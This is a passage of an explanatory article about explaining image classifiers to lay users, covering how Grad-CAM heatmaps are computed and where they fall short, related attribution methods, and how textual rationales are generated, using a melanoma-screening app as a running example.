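# Explaining image classifiers to non-experts: Grad-CAM heatmaps and textual rationales

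## What the explanations are and what transparency asks of them

Explainable artificial intelligence is research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Explanations of image classifiers commonly take one of two forms. A heatmap, or saliency map, lays colours over the image to mark the regions said to have influenced the output. Gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM), one of the most widely used methods, builds the heatmap from a late layer of the classifier. A textual rationale, which a language model can write, gives reasons for the output in ordinary language.

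Suppose a woman photographs a mole on her arm with a phone app that can return one of two labels: "melanoma", a dangerous skin cancer, or "nevus", the medical word for an ordinary mole. The app returns "melanoma" with 82 per cent confidence, a heatmap with a red patch over part of the mole, and a short paragraph describing the mole as asymmetric, with an irregular border and uneven colour.

The case is invented but close to real ones. Melanoma classifiers are already starting to appear in consumer self-screening apps, according to *More than skin deep* (2024), an article from the University of Washington's Allen School. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed much the same screen to 623 members of the public. Everyone saw a photograph with the classifier's label. One group saw only the confidence figure beside it, while others saw a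 Grad-CAM heatmap, a set of similar images or a written explanation.

### How a classifier arrives at a label

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and picks one label from a fixed list. The picture enters as a grid of numbers, which record the brightness of each colour at each point. The program multiplies, adds and trims these numbers through many successive layers until it has a single number for each label, the class score, and the label with the highest score wins. The confidence figure is usually just the scores again, rescaled so that they add up to 100 per cent. With two labels the standard formula is

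confidence in melanoma = e^(melanoma score) / (e^(melanoma score) + e^(nevus score))

so scores of 2.0 and 0.5 come out at about 82 per cent. Nothing in the formula guarantees that 82 of every 100 moles with that figure are melanomas. Developers have to check that separately, against diagnoses they already know to be right.

Training sets the numbers by which the program multiplies. Developers feed in photographs with known labels, measure how far the scores are from the right answer, and adjust every number slightly to reduce the error, repeating the process many times. Xu and colleagues assembled 108,585 skin images, including 24,746 nevi and 8,686 melanomas, and allowed each model up to 30,000 rounds of adjustment with 64 images per round.

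The finished classifier consists of millions of these learned numbers. Anyone with the file can print them out, but reading them doesn't reveal why an image received its label. No single number stands for "irregular border"; each one helps score many different images, and its contribution depends on the values of the others. Training rewarded correct labels, whatever pattern in the pixels produced them, and didn't require reasons. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes such systems as opaque to doctors, patients, regulators and even their own developers.

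Some of the patterns are spurious cues, which predict the label in the training data but have no real bearing on it. For example, clinicians lay a small ruler beside moles that worry them, so rulers appear more often in photographs of melanomas. *CAMEO* (2026) lists rulers among the background correlations that skin classifiers pick up, and *ICON decomposition* (2026) adds surgical ink, sticking plasters and camera reflections.

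*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) directly tested the effect of surgical ink. Researchers photographed the same 130 skin lesions, 107 harmless moles (nevi) and 23 melanomas, with and without violet marks from a surgical pen. They then ran the pictures through a classifier that had European approval as a medical device. The classifier correctly labelled 84.1 per cent of the nevi as harmless without ink, but only 45.8 per cent with it. The pen marks were the only change, and they led to 41 more false alarms. Cropping the photographs down to the mole raised the figure to 97.2 per cent, higher than for the unmarked photographs, so other things around the moles may also have caused errors. The researchers suspected that ink had been common in the melanoma photographs used for training.

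### Faithfulness and plausibility

The woman with the phone is a lay user, a person with no training in machine learning or in the subject the model judges, here dermatology. She doesn't know enough about skin to check the label herself, and she couldn't check it against the program even if she had the file, so she can judge it only by the explanation.

Both explanations on her screen are post hoc, meaning that software produced them for a finished model or decision and they played no part in making the decision. Some researchers instead build classifiers whose reasoning is meant to be readable from the start, though Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) count most existing methods as post hoc in *Help Me Help the AI*. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a position paper about language software, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) add that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until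 somebody has tested it.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue for distinguishing an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what determined the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

An explanation can be true of the image and still be unfaithful to the classifier. Suppose a doctor had circled the woman's mole in violet ink the day before, and the ink tipped the classifier from "nevus" to "melanoma". The app sends the photograph and the label to a language model, asks for reasons, and gets back the paragraph about asymmetry, border and colour. Every word of it may be true of the mole, and a dermatologist might agree with it, but it is unfaithful because border and colour did not tip the label. If she washes off the ink and takes the picture again, the app returns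 "nevus", even though the border is just as irregular. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a study of models that handle images and text together, makes the general point that even an objectively correct explanation is unfaithful if the model reached its answer another way.

The arrangement in this example is close to the one Xu and colleagues used. Their own classifier made the diagnosis. They then gave the photograph and the label to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, and instructed it to explain the diagnosis, including when the diagnosis was wrong. In one case the classifier had mistaken an atypical but benign mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V gave reasons for that diagnosis, including "The shape of one half does not match the other half". This text was misleading about the mole, but a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether it was also unfaithful to the classifier.

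An explanation can also be faithful but sound implausible. "Violet pixels to the upper left of the mole" would be a faithful explanation for the inked photograph, and most people would take it for a malfunction, even though it would be the most useful information the app could give her.

### Five questions a lay user may have

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed 20 designers of AI products at IBM and compiled a bank of the questions that users put to such systems. Five questions, most of them close relatives of entries in that bank, cover what the woman might want to know:

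1. Where did the model look?
2. What did it see there?
3. Why this label and not another?
4. What would change the answer?
5. Should I rely on it?

"Look" and "see" are her words, and a loose fit for a program that multiplies numbers, but they are how people ask.

A heatmap shows which region influenced the classifier, but not which feature of that region mattered, and the two are easy to confuse. A red patch over the edge of a mole could reflect the colour, texture or outline there, or perhaps a hair. *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) describes users who know where to focus but still do not understand why the region is relevant. Some properties, such as the overall brightness of an image, have no location, as *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out.

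*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that people who ask why an event happened usually mean why it happened instead of some other event. Asking why a classifier chose one label and not another makes that alternative explicit. With two labels, only one alternative is possible. A classifier that covers 34 skin conditions, like the one Xu and colleagues built for a separate study of doctors, has 33 alternatives to any label, and the features that distinguish melanoma from a nevus may differ from those that distinguish it from a wart-like growth.

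People ask what would change the answer when they want to do something about it. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) ties the question to recourse, and so to the smallest or most practical change that would give a different result. The woman cannot alter her mole, but she can alter the photograph. Kim and colleagues heard this from users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from pictures and sound recordings. One wanted to know "What would I have to do to change this photo" so that the app would understand it better. (Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 people, of whom only three were beginners in both birds and AI, so most of the group were not lay users in the strict sense.)

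The user's consequential decision is whether to rely on the label. Over-reliance means following a model's output when it is wrong. Calibrated trust rises and falls with how often the model is right. In Xu and colleagues' study, each member of the public judged 12 photographs, of which the classifier labelled ten correctly and two incorrectly. A person who always followed the classifier would score 83.3 per cent but over-rely twice, while someone who ignored it would never over-rely but would lose the benefit of ten correct answers. Ideally, a user would rely on the classifier for the ten and reject its answers for the two. An explanation that raises trust equally in all twelve does not help the user do this. Liao and colleagues also distinguish appropriate trust from greater trust, and note that product teams tend to worry about users who trust too little.

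### Transparency about the model and help with the decision

Four of the five questions are about the classifier. The question of reliance is about what the woman should do next. An explanation can help answer one kind of question without helping answer the other.

Transparency requires an account of the model that is faithful and that its reader can follow. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, include both requirements in their definition of explainability, but the two are in tension. A printout of every learned number would be complete but unreadable, while a readable sentence about the border omits nearly everything else. Jacovi and Goldberg concede that any explanation is an approximation and loses information. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose asking instead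 how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. This seems the right standard for a phone app too, though it is only useful if someone measures how faithful the app's explanations are.

An explanation helps someone checking a mole if it leads her to see a doctor when she should and stay at home when she need not. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system to show that an explanation can help without being transparent. Its text heatmaps highlight random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, follow the model more often when it is right, and do better at their task. Yet the highlighting doesn't reflect how the model made its decision. An image version would place a red patch on the mole whenever the label is correct and on bare skin whenever it is not.

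An explanation can also be transparent without being helpful. If a perfectly faithful heatmap shows that a dark area at the lower edge of the mole drove the score, the woman learns something true about the classifier. But she doesn't know whether dark areas at the edge matter in melanoma, so she is no closer to knowing whether to book an appointment. Reading that the app is wrong about one photograph in six might help her more, even though it wouldn't explain how the app arrived at this label.

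An explanation that helps the user may be enough, since she is interested in the mole and not in the software. The people Kim and colleagues interviewed wanted practical information more than system details, and one preferred not to know how the app worked so as not to "ruin the mystique". Doctors are not lay users, but a designer of a clinical tool told Liao and colleagues that they dislike explanations amounting to "this is how I do it, take it or leave it".

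Invented explanations help users only because the ones that look better tend to accompany correct predictions. A new phone camera or a clinic that uses a different pen could break that correlation, and the user would get no warning. A faithful explanation might reveal that the model was relying on the ink. Some people also need the actual grounds of a decision, whether or not those grounds improve their own choices. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for her.

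### What different kinds of evidence can establish

People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it because, as Jacovi and Goldberg put it, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not have needed the explanation. The evidence has to come from mathematical proofs and tests on models. A proof can show that a method must fail for every model that meets certain conditions, but not how often the classifiers in use meet them. Tests check an explanation against the model's behaviour. For example, researchers blank out the region the heatmap marked, or add ink to the skin in the image, and see whether the class score changes. The results apply to the models and images tested. Different tests also rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that their results can vary across tasks and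 models.

Controlled experiments measure whether an explanation helps people. If researchers randomly assign participants to see a heatmap, a rationale or a bare label, a difference in how well the groups decide is due to the display. Better decisions do not show that the display was faithful, for the reason given in the punctuation example. Interviews and ratings capture plausibility, what people want and how well they feel they understand. That feeling can be mistaken. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) cautions that an unfaithful but plausible explanation may deceive users about how a model behaves. Consumer products and the laws that govern them are evidence of what people get to see and what companies owe them, but not of whether the explanations work. Applying results from doctors or engineers to lay users requires care, since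 a doctor can check the paragraph about asymmetry and border against years of looking at moles.

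## How Grad-CAM turns a classifier's activity into a heatmap

The red patch on the woman's phone comes from a calculation that the app runs after the classifier outputs "melanoma". Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced this calculation in *Grad-CAM*. It uses a trained classifier, a photograph and a class to explain. It leaves the classifier unchanged and requires little computation, only one run of the image forward through the network and one partial run backward.

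### Feature maps and gradients

Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM for convolutional neural networks, then the standard kind of image classifier. These networks slide small grids of learned numbers, called filters, across the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid with high numbers where the filter's pattern is present and zeros where it is absent. Early filters respond to simple patterns such as edges and patches of colour. Later filters work on the feature maps of earlier ones, so they respond to larger and more complicated patterns, and their own feature maps are coarser. In many networks, a few more layers then combine the last feature maps across all locations to produce the class scores.

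Grad-CAM usually takes its feature maps from the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues expected this layer to offer the best compromise between detecting patterns complex enough to resemble parts of objects and preserving where they appear in the image. In VGG-16, one of the networks they used, this layer has 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells each.

Feature maps record which patterns are in the photograph regardless of the label, and Grad-CAM uses gradients to connect them to one class. The gradient of the melanoma score with respect to a cell is the rate at which the score would change if the number in that cell rose slightly. A gradient of 2 means that raising the cell by 0.1 would raise the score by about 0.2, and a negative gradient means that raising the cell would lower the score. Software computes the gradients for all the cells in one backward pass, using the same technique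 that developers use to adjust the network in training.

### The formula

For each feature map, Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all the cells, which gives the map a single weight:

α_k = (1/Z) × Σ_i,j ∂y_c / ∂A_k(i,j)

It then multiplies every map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell and replaces negative totals with zero:

L_c(i,j) = ReLU( Σ_k α_k × A_k(i,j) )

The symbols have these meanings:

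- c is the class to explain, here "melanoma", and y_c is its class score before the conversion to a confidence figure.
- A_k is the feature map with the number k, and A_k(i,j) is the value in its row i and column j.
- ∂y_c / ∂A_k(i,j) is the gradient of the score with respect to that cell.
- Z is the number of cells in a map, 196 for a grid of 14 by 14.
- α_k is the weight of map k for class c. Another class would give the same map another weight.
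- Σ means "add up", over all cells in the first formula and over all maps in the second.
- ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.
- L_c is the finished heatmap, still as small as the feature maps.

Software then stretches L_c to the size of the photograph, filling in intermediate values between neighbouring cells. It rescales the numbers to run from 0 to 1 and assigns colours, commonly blue for the lowest and red for the highest.

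### A worked example

A small example network has only two feature maps, each two by two cells. The first responds to uneven pigment and the second to smooth, even colour, though real feature maps seldom correspond to such clear concepts. The first map is A1 = [[4,4],[0,0]], with gradients [[2,0],[0,0]]. The second is A2 = [[0,0],[0,2]], with gradients [[0,0],[0,-2]].

The weight of the first map is (2 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5, and the weight of the second is (0 + 0 + 0 − 2) / 4 = −0.5. The rest is multiplication and addition:

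| Cell | A1 | Gradient for A1 | A2 | Gradient for A2 | 0.5 × A1 − 0.5 × A2 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Upper right | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Lower left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower right | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The final map is [[2,2],[0,0]]. On the phone, the top half of the picture would be red and the bottom half blue.

The upper right cell is as red as the upper left, although its gradient was zero, so a slight change there would not have affected the score. It is red because averaging gave the whole first map a weight that came from only one of its cells. This example can be developed into a mathematical proof that averaging may mark regions the model did not use. HiResCAM, a variant that Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) describe in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, skips the averaging and multiplies each cell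 by its own gradient. In the example, it would give 8 in the upper left cell and zero everywhere else.

### Why Grad-CAM averages: the earlier method, CAM

Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping (CAM), which helps explain the averaging. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) presented CAM in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. They wanted to locate objects using a network trained only on labels, without boxes drawn around the objects.

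CAM works only on networks that average the cells of each of their last feature maps and compute each class score as a weighted sum of those averages. CAM reads these learned weights from the network, multiplies each feature map by its weight for the class, and adds up the maps. Apart from a constant factor, the cells of the resulting heatmap add up to the class score, so the heatmap shows how the whole score divides among locations in the last layer.

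In such a network, raising any cell of a feature map by one raises the map's average by 1/Z and the score by the map's weight divided by Z. The gradient is therefore the same in every cell, so averaging it loses no information. Grad-CAM's weights equal CAM's, again apart from a constant that disappears when the software rescales the colours. In a network that ends differently, the gradients can vary from cell to cell, as in the worked example, and the average is only an approximation.

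Few networks had the final layers that CAM needs, so Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild existing ones. They replaced the final layers and trained the networks further on 1.3 million images. This usually made the classifiers slightly worse. On a standard test, VGGnet's error rate rose from 31.2 to 33.4 per cent. The error rate of AlexNet, an older network, rose from 42.6 to 51.1 per cent before they put two extra layers back. A developer who rebuilds a skin classifier this way gets an explanation of the rebuilt classifier, not the original. Grad-CAM became popular largely because it works without changing the network.

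### What the heatmap leaves out

Replacing negative totals with zero removes whatever counted against the class. In the worked example, the even colour in the lower right lowered the melanoma score, but that corner is the same blue as the lower left, where neither pattern was present. Evidence can also cancel out earlier, when the feature maps are added. If one map contributes strong evidence for melanoma in a cell and another contributes equally strong evidence against it, the total is zero and the cell looks the same as one with no evidence either way.

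Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values because these probably belonged to other objects in the picture. They tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by drawing a box around the highlighted area and comparing it with a box drawn by a person. Without the ReLU step, the error rate rose from 59.65 to 74.98 per cent. This is good evidence that the step helps locate objects, but a map can outline a dog well and still omit the evidence that lowered the score. The same paper shows that evidence by reversing the sign of the gradients. In the worked example this gives [[0,0],[0,1]], a map of the evidence against melanoma, which the woman might also want to see.

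Fine detail disappears because the grid is so small. VGG-16 takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels and has a grid of 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels. GoogLeNet, another network that Zhou and colleagues used, had a final grid of only 7 by 7. The smooth outline of the red patch on the phone comes from stretching the grid and does not trace anything the classifier detected. Selvaraju and colleagues report that their maps failed to highlight bicycles in one picture, probably because the frames were too thin for the grid. A hair across a mole could be lost in the same way. The blocks are also less separate than they look, since each cell in a late layer draws on a much larger area of the photograph than the block it colours.

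The heatmap cannot show which property of a region mattered, because the addition merges 512 feature maps into one total per cell. A total of 2, for example, could come from pigment or from outline. In one experiment in the original paper, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, using pictures from an image search engine. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hair, and the researchers inferred that the classifier was relying on gender. The training pictures supported this inference, since 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors, accuracy on test pictures rose from 82 to 90 per cent. They could see from the heatmaps that the face mattered, but to work out what about the face mattered they needed a suspicion about stereotypes and access to the training data, which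 a lay user with a phone does not have.

A Grad-CAM heatmap also doesn't show how regions combined to produce the score. For example, one classifier might add two cells, giving a score of a + b, while another multiplies them, giving a × b. If both cells hold the value 1, all the gradients are 1 in both classifiers, and the two heatmaps are identical. Yet blanking out one cell halves the first score and reduces the second to zero. Dermatologists distinguish between a sign that is worrying by itself and one that is worrying only in combination with another, but a Grad-CAM map can't show this difference.

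A gradient measures how the score would respond to a slight change in a pattern, which may differ from how much the pattern contributed. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a score that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. If the input is 2, the gradient is zero, even though the input is responsible for the entire score. If the melanoma score levelled off like this for some pattern, Grad-CAM would give that pattern's feature map a weight of zero, and the heatmap would not show the pattern. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 papers on this family of methods, lists this problem and coarse maps among the recurring weaknesses.

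### Guided Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues tried to restore the fine detail by combining their heatmap with guided backpropagation, a technique from *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014). Guided backpropagation carries gradients back to the individual pixels, but blocks them at every unit that was inactive for the image or would pass on a negative gradient. The result looks like a crisp drawing of the edges and textures in the photograph, though Springenberg and colleagues note that it is not a true gradient.

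Guided backpropagation has the opposite weakness to Grad-CAM, because its output barely depends on the chosen class. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, it produces almost the same drawing for "boxer" as for "tiger cat". Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the photograph and multiplies it by the drawing, pixel by pixel, which leaves only the part of the drawing inside the highlighted region. For "tiger cat", the result shows the cat's stripes, ears and eyes.

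The stripes may show what the model responded to there, but their detail comes from the drawing, which hardly depends on the class. The sharpness is therefore little evidence of what distinguished a tiger cat from other animals. On a mole, the same technique would bring out the border and any hairs inside the red patch, whether or not they had influenced the choice between melanoma and nevus. Selvaraju and colleagues used the combined picture, not the plain heatmap, in their studies with people.

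### Choosing the class, the layer and the colours

The same photograph can produce different Grad-CAM maps, depending on the class being explained, the layer used and how numbers are turned into colours. In an app, the developer normally makes these choices, and the user sees only the result.

The heatmap can change greatly depending on the class it is computed for. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the CAM map for "dome" covers the round upper part of a domed building, while the map for "palace" covers the flat lower part. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a question-answering network for the colour of a fire hydrant that was red below and yellow on top. The map for "red" highlighted the lower part, the map for "yellow" highlighted the cap, and the map for "yellow and red" highlighted the whole hydrant.

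Grad-CAM can draw a map for any class the classifier knows, even one to which it assigns almost no confidence. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat too slightly for a person to notice, but the change made VGG-16 label it "airliner" with over 99.99 per cent confidence. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the dog and the cat, although the network's confidence in both classes was close to zero. The researchers took this as a sign that the method is robust. It also means that a sensible map is no evidence that the classifier favours the class.

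A map for one class does not show why that class scored higher than another. In an app with two labels, the confidence depends only on the difference between the two scores. If a dark area raises the melanoma and nevus scores by the same amount, it doesn't affect the confidence but can still be bright red on the melanoma map. Finer-CAM, one of the methods in the review by Eshghi and colleagues, instead explains the difference between the class's score and that of a similar class. This comes much closer to answering the woman's question of why the app gave melanoma rather than nevus. It works best when the second class is a plausible alternative, and the developer again has to pick that class.

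Selvaraju and colleagues found that their maps located objects progressively less well when taken from earlier convolutional layers, whose filters respond to small local features. They recommend the last convolutional layer partly because it often produces the "best looking" maps. That is a judgement of plausibility, and a messy map from an earlier layer might be an equally accurate record of what that layer contributed. LayerCAM, another method in the review, weights each location separately, which makes maps from early layers usable, and merges them with later ones to recover some detail.

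Rescaling the colours hides how strong the evidence is. The usual formula subtracts the map's lowest value from every cell, then divides by the difference between the highest and lowest values. The strongest cell always becomes 1 and turns red, however weak it was. The maps [[2,2],[0,0]] and [[0.02,0.02],[0,0]] therefore produce exactly the same picture. A red patch marks the strongest evidence in one photograph, which may still be weak, so the woman can't learn anything by comparing how red two of her moles are in separate photographs.

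The colours also have no fixed meaning. In one figure of the original *Grad-CAM* paper, red marks support for the class in the Grad-CAM panels, but blue marks it in the panels beside them, which the researchers made by covering parts of the image. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of microscope images of tissue, uses a scale from −1 to 1 on which red marks evidence for the class and blue marks evidence against it. On an ordinary Grad-CAM map, blue means only that there is little or no positive evidence. Someone who has seen one kind of map could easily misread another, and can't check what the colours mean if an app has no legend.

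### Vision transformers

Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps for Grad-CAM to use. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and turns each one into a token, a long list of numbers. The standard design adds an extra classification token. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each token with information from all the others. After the last layer, the network computes the class scores from the classification token.

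To apply Grad-CAM, developers treat each patch token as a location in the image. A common model divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patches. The software sets aside the classification token and arranges the other 196 tokens in a 14-by-14 grid, in the order of the original patches. The first number in every token forms one feature map, the second number forms another, and so on. The formula then applies as before.

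Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* that the grid is only a way to draw the heatmap and does not imply that the network stores information by location. After several layers of attention, the token for the lower left patch contains information from the entire photograph, so a red square in that corner may reflect something on the far side of the photograph. Convolutional networks have a milder form of this problem, since their cells also draw on a wider area, but their filters tie each cell to its surroundings.

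The choice of layer also becomes much harder. Each layer of a transformer has several sets of numbers that could serve as feature maps, and the software can take its weights from the gradients of either the patch tokens or the classification token. Wall and colleagues counted well over 100 plausible maps for a single standard model. Of the many they drew for one photograph of a terrier, some highlighted the dog, while others highlighted the surroundings or looked almost like a negative of the expected map. Some maps from the final layer were nearly blank, because only the classification token feeds into the scores at that point and the gradients of the patch tokens are therefore close to zero.

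With so many maps available, a researcher can pick the most convincing one, perhaps unintentionally, without readers knowing. Wall and colleagues read 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. Only 26 justified their adaptation or explicitly relied on earlier work that had described one. Another 101 cited only methods made for convolutional networks, and 13 cited nothing. The sample came from selected journals and conferences, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. Wall and colleagues argue that "we used Grad-CAM" does not identify a particular calculation, which makes the resulting heatmap hard to check. They do not argue that Grad-CAM fails on transformers or that one version is right.

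### Other heatmap methods

Researchers often compare Grad-CAM with three methods that assign credit to parts of the image in other ways.

Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, avoids the flat-score problem. The software starts from a baseline, usually a black image, and turns it into the photograph in small steps. It averages each pixel's gradient over these steps and multiplies the average by how much the pixel has changed. The results add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's. The choice of baseline matters for dark moles. If the baseline is black, a completely black pixel does not change, so it receives no credit even if its blackness was decisive.

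Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* to explain classifiers of any kind using only their inputs and outputs. For an image, the software divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out random combinations of them, often about a thousand times, and records the classifier's score each time. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the score from which patches were visible, and highlights the patches with the largest weights. The result depends on how the software divided the picture. *LIMEcraft* (2021) lets users draw the patches themselves, and also criticises LIME for not showing which features of a patch mattered.

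*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the class score backwards through the network. Each layer redistributes the score to the layer before it, keeping the total the same, until the score is divided among the pixels. A pixel's share can be positive or negative, so unlike Grad-CAM, this method keeps the evidence against the class.

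## How textual rationales are generated

A language model writes one word at a time. It computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's inputs, the text so far and the numbers learned in training. Any information in the paragraph on the woman's phone about why the classifier chose "melanoma" must come from one of these three sources. Developers have four main ways of producing such a paragraph, and some of them give the language model very little of this information.

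### Generators trained on human sentences

In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) built what they believed was the first deep neural network to justify an image label in free text. They distinguished introspective explanations, which describe how the model reached its output (for example, "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation"), from justifications, which describe how the visible evidence fits the output (for example, "because it has red eyes"). They chose to generate justifications, which they thought more useful to non-experts, so the text was not meant to be faithful to the model's reasoning.

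The classifier distinguished 200 species of North American birds with 84 per cent accuracy. It passed the text generator the predicted species and 8,192 numbers from its second-to-last layer, which summarise the photograph. The generator therefore received some of the information behind the decision, but no indication of which numbers had counted towards the predicted species.

The training data came from 11,788 photographs with five sentences each. People had written these sentences to describe the birds, and nobody had asked them why a bird belonged to its species. In simplified form, training adjusted the generator to raise this quantity:

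log p(human sentence | photograph, species) + λ × p(species | generated sentence)

The first term rises when the generator gives a higher probability to the words people wrote. For the second term, a separate program predicts the species from the generated sentence alone, and the term rises with the probability that program gives to the correct species. The number λ sets the balance between the two. Both terms favour sentences that sound like they were written by someone who knows birds, and neither depends on how the classifier reached its label. If the classifier recognised grebes by the water around them, a generator that wrote about red eyes would still score well.

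The reward worked, in that the program that guessed species from text was right for 59 per cent of the generated sentences, compared with 22 per cent of human sentences it had not seen before. Hendricks and colleagues note that this comparison favours the generator, which was trained to satisfy that program. Much of the content came from the label. Given a photograph of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", the generator described "a small bird with a red belly and a blue head", colours that the bird did not have. Two experienced bird watchers, rather than lay users, ranked sentences from five versions of the system for 91 photographs. The full system had the best average rank, 2.78, but a version given only the species name came close, at 2.92.

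*Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) describes a remedy for sentences that mention colours the bird doesn't have. A second model, the critic, checks whether phrases from the sentence, such as "red belly", match the image. This makes the text more likely to describe the bird correctly, but it doesn't test whether the red belly affected the classifier's decision.

In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) trained a system on reasons instead of descriptions. They showed people photographs of someone doing a named activity and asked them to complete the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because", which produced 54,090 reasons for 18,030 photographs. Another collection held 41,817 reasons for answers to questions about pictures. Judges rated 38.2 per cent of the system's reasons for correct activity labels at least as good as human ones, compared with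 22.9 per cent when the same system was trained on descriptions.

Their system first predicts an answer. A second component then uses the picture, question and answer to compute a 14 by 14 grid of weights that marks the evidence. It writes a sentence based on the weighted picture, and the user sees both the sentence and the highlighted evidence. Sometimes one is more helpful than the other. When asked whether a man was leaning forward, the system wrote "because he is riding a wave", which is true but uninformative, while the highlighted region showed him leaning. For a question about whether the sky was cloudy, the sentence was clearer than a highlighted patch of sky.

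The answering component computes its own grid of weights before the explanation's grid is produced, so the pointing does not show which parts of the image influenced the answer. Park and colleagues compared both grids with regions that people had marked as evidence, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none. For activities, the answering component's grid scored 0.01 and the explanation's grid 0.39. For questions about pictures, the scores were 0.22 and 0.34. The researchers count this as an improvement. The explanation's grid is more plausible, but the grid that contributed to the answer matches people's markings less closely. *Attentive Explanations* (2016), an earlier version of this work, concluded that a model need not attend to the same evidence when it makes a decision and when it justifies it.

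The system also justified its mistakes. When it wrongly labelled an activity "vacuuming", it pointed to something that looked like a vacuum cleaner and wrote a matching reason. Park and colleagues found that explanations helped people guess whether the system had been right, raising their accuracy from 51.5 to 80.5 per cent. However, these people could see the correct answer, which the woman with the phone does not have. If the correct answer was a different activity, an explanation about vacuuming would have shown them that the system was wrong.

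*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) ties the generator more closely to the classifier. It explains classifiers that process images and text together, such as detectors of offensive memes. The generator, a small language model, starts from the classifier's internal summary of the input. During training, a copy of the classifier's final layers has to recover the decision from the generator's output. The copy and the original also have to react alike when the researchers replace some of their internal values with values from another input. This encourages the generator's output to carry information about the decision, but that information may not reach the user, because the copy receives the generator's scores for every possible word and the user sees only the words chosen. The generator still learns its wording from human explanations because, as Bandyopadhyay and colleagues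 note, no true explanations of the classifier's decisions exist to train on.

### Models that explain their own answers

A vision-language model takes in pictures and text and writes text. If the woman sends her photograph to a general-purpose assistant and asks about the mole, one network can produce both the answer and the reasons, without a separate classifier. Developers can have it write either part first, a distinction that *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* draws between predict-then-explain and explain-then-predict systems. For a picture x, an answer a and reasons r, the probability of the whole text is

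- answer first: p(a | x) × p(r | x, a)
- reasons first: p(r | x) × p(a | x, r)

where p(a | x) means the probability of the answer given the picture.

If a model writes its answer, such as "melanoma", before its reasons, the reasons cannot affect that answer. They may still be faithful, because the model can use the internal values it computed for the image and the answer, which a separate program could not do. But the model may equally write whatever reasons usually follow such an image and answer.

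Reasons written before the answer, often called a chain of thought, become part of the input for the answer and can therefore influence it. Suppose a model gives "melanoma" a probability of 0.8 after writing "the border is irregular", but only 0.3 after "the border is smooth". The words about the border then affect the answer. If the probability is 0.8 in both cases, the words had no effect and the model took its answer straight from the picture. The user would read the same text either way, but researchers can tell the two cases apart by editing the reasons and checking whether the answer changes.

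Even reasons that influence the answer can leave out what originally led to it. Violet ink at the edge of the mole might lead the model to write "the border is irregular", and those words might then lead it to answer "melanoma". The rationale would accurately reflect the last step but omit the ink's influence.

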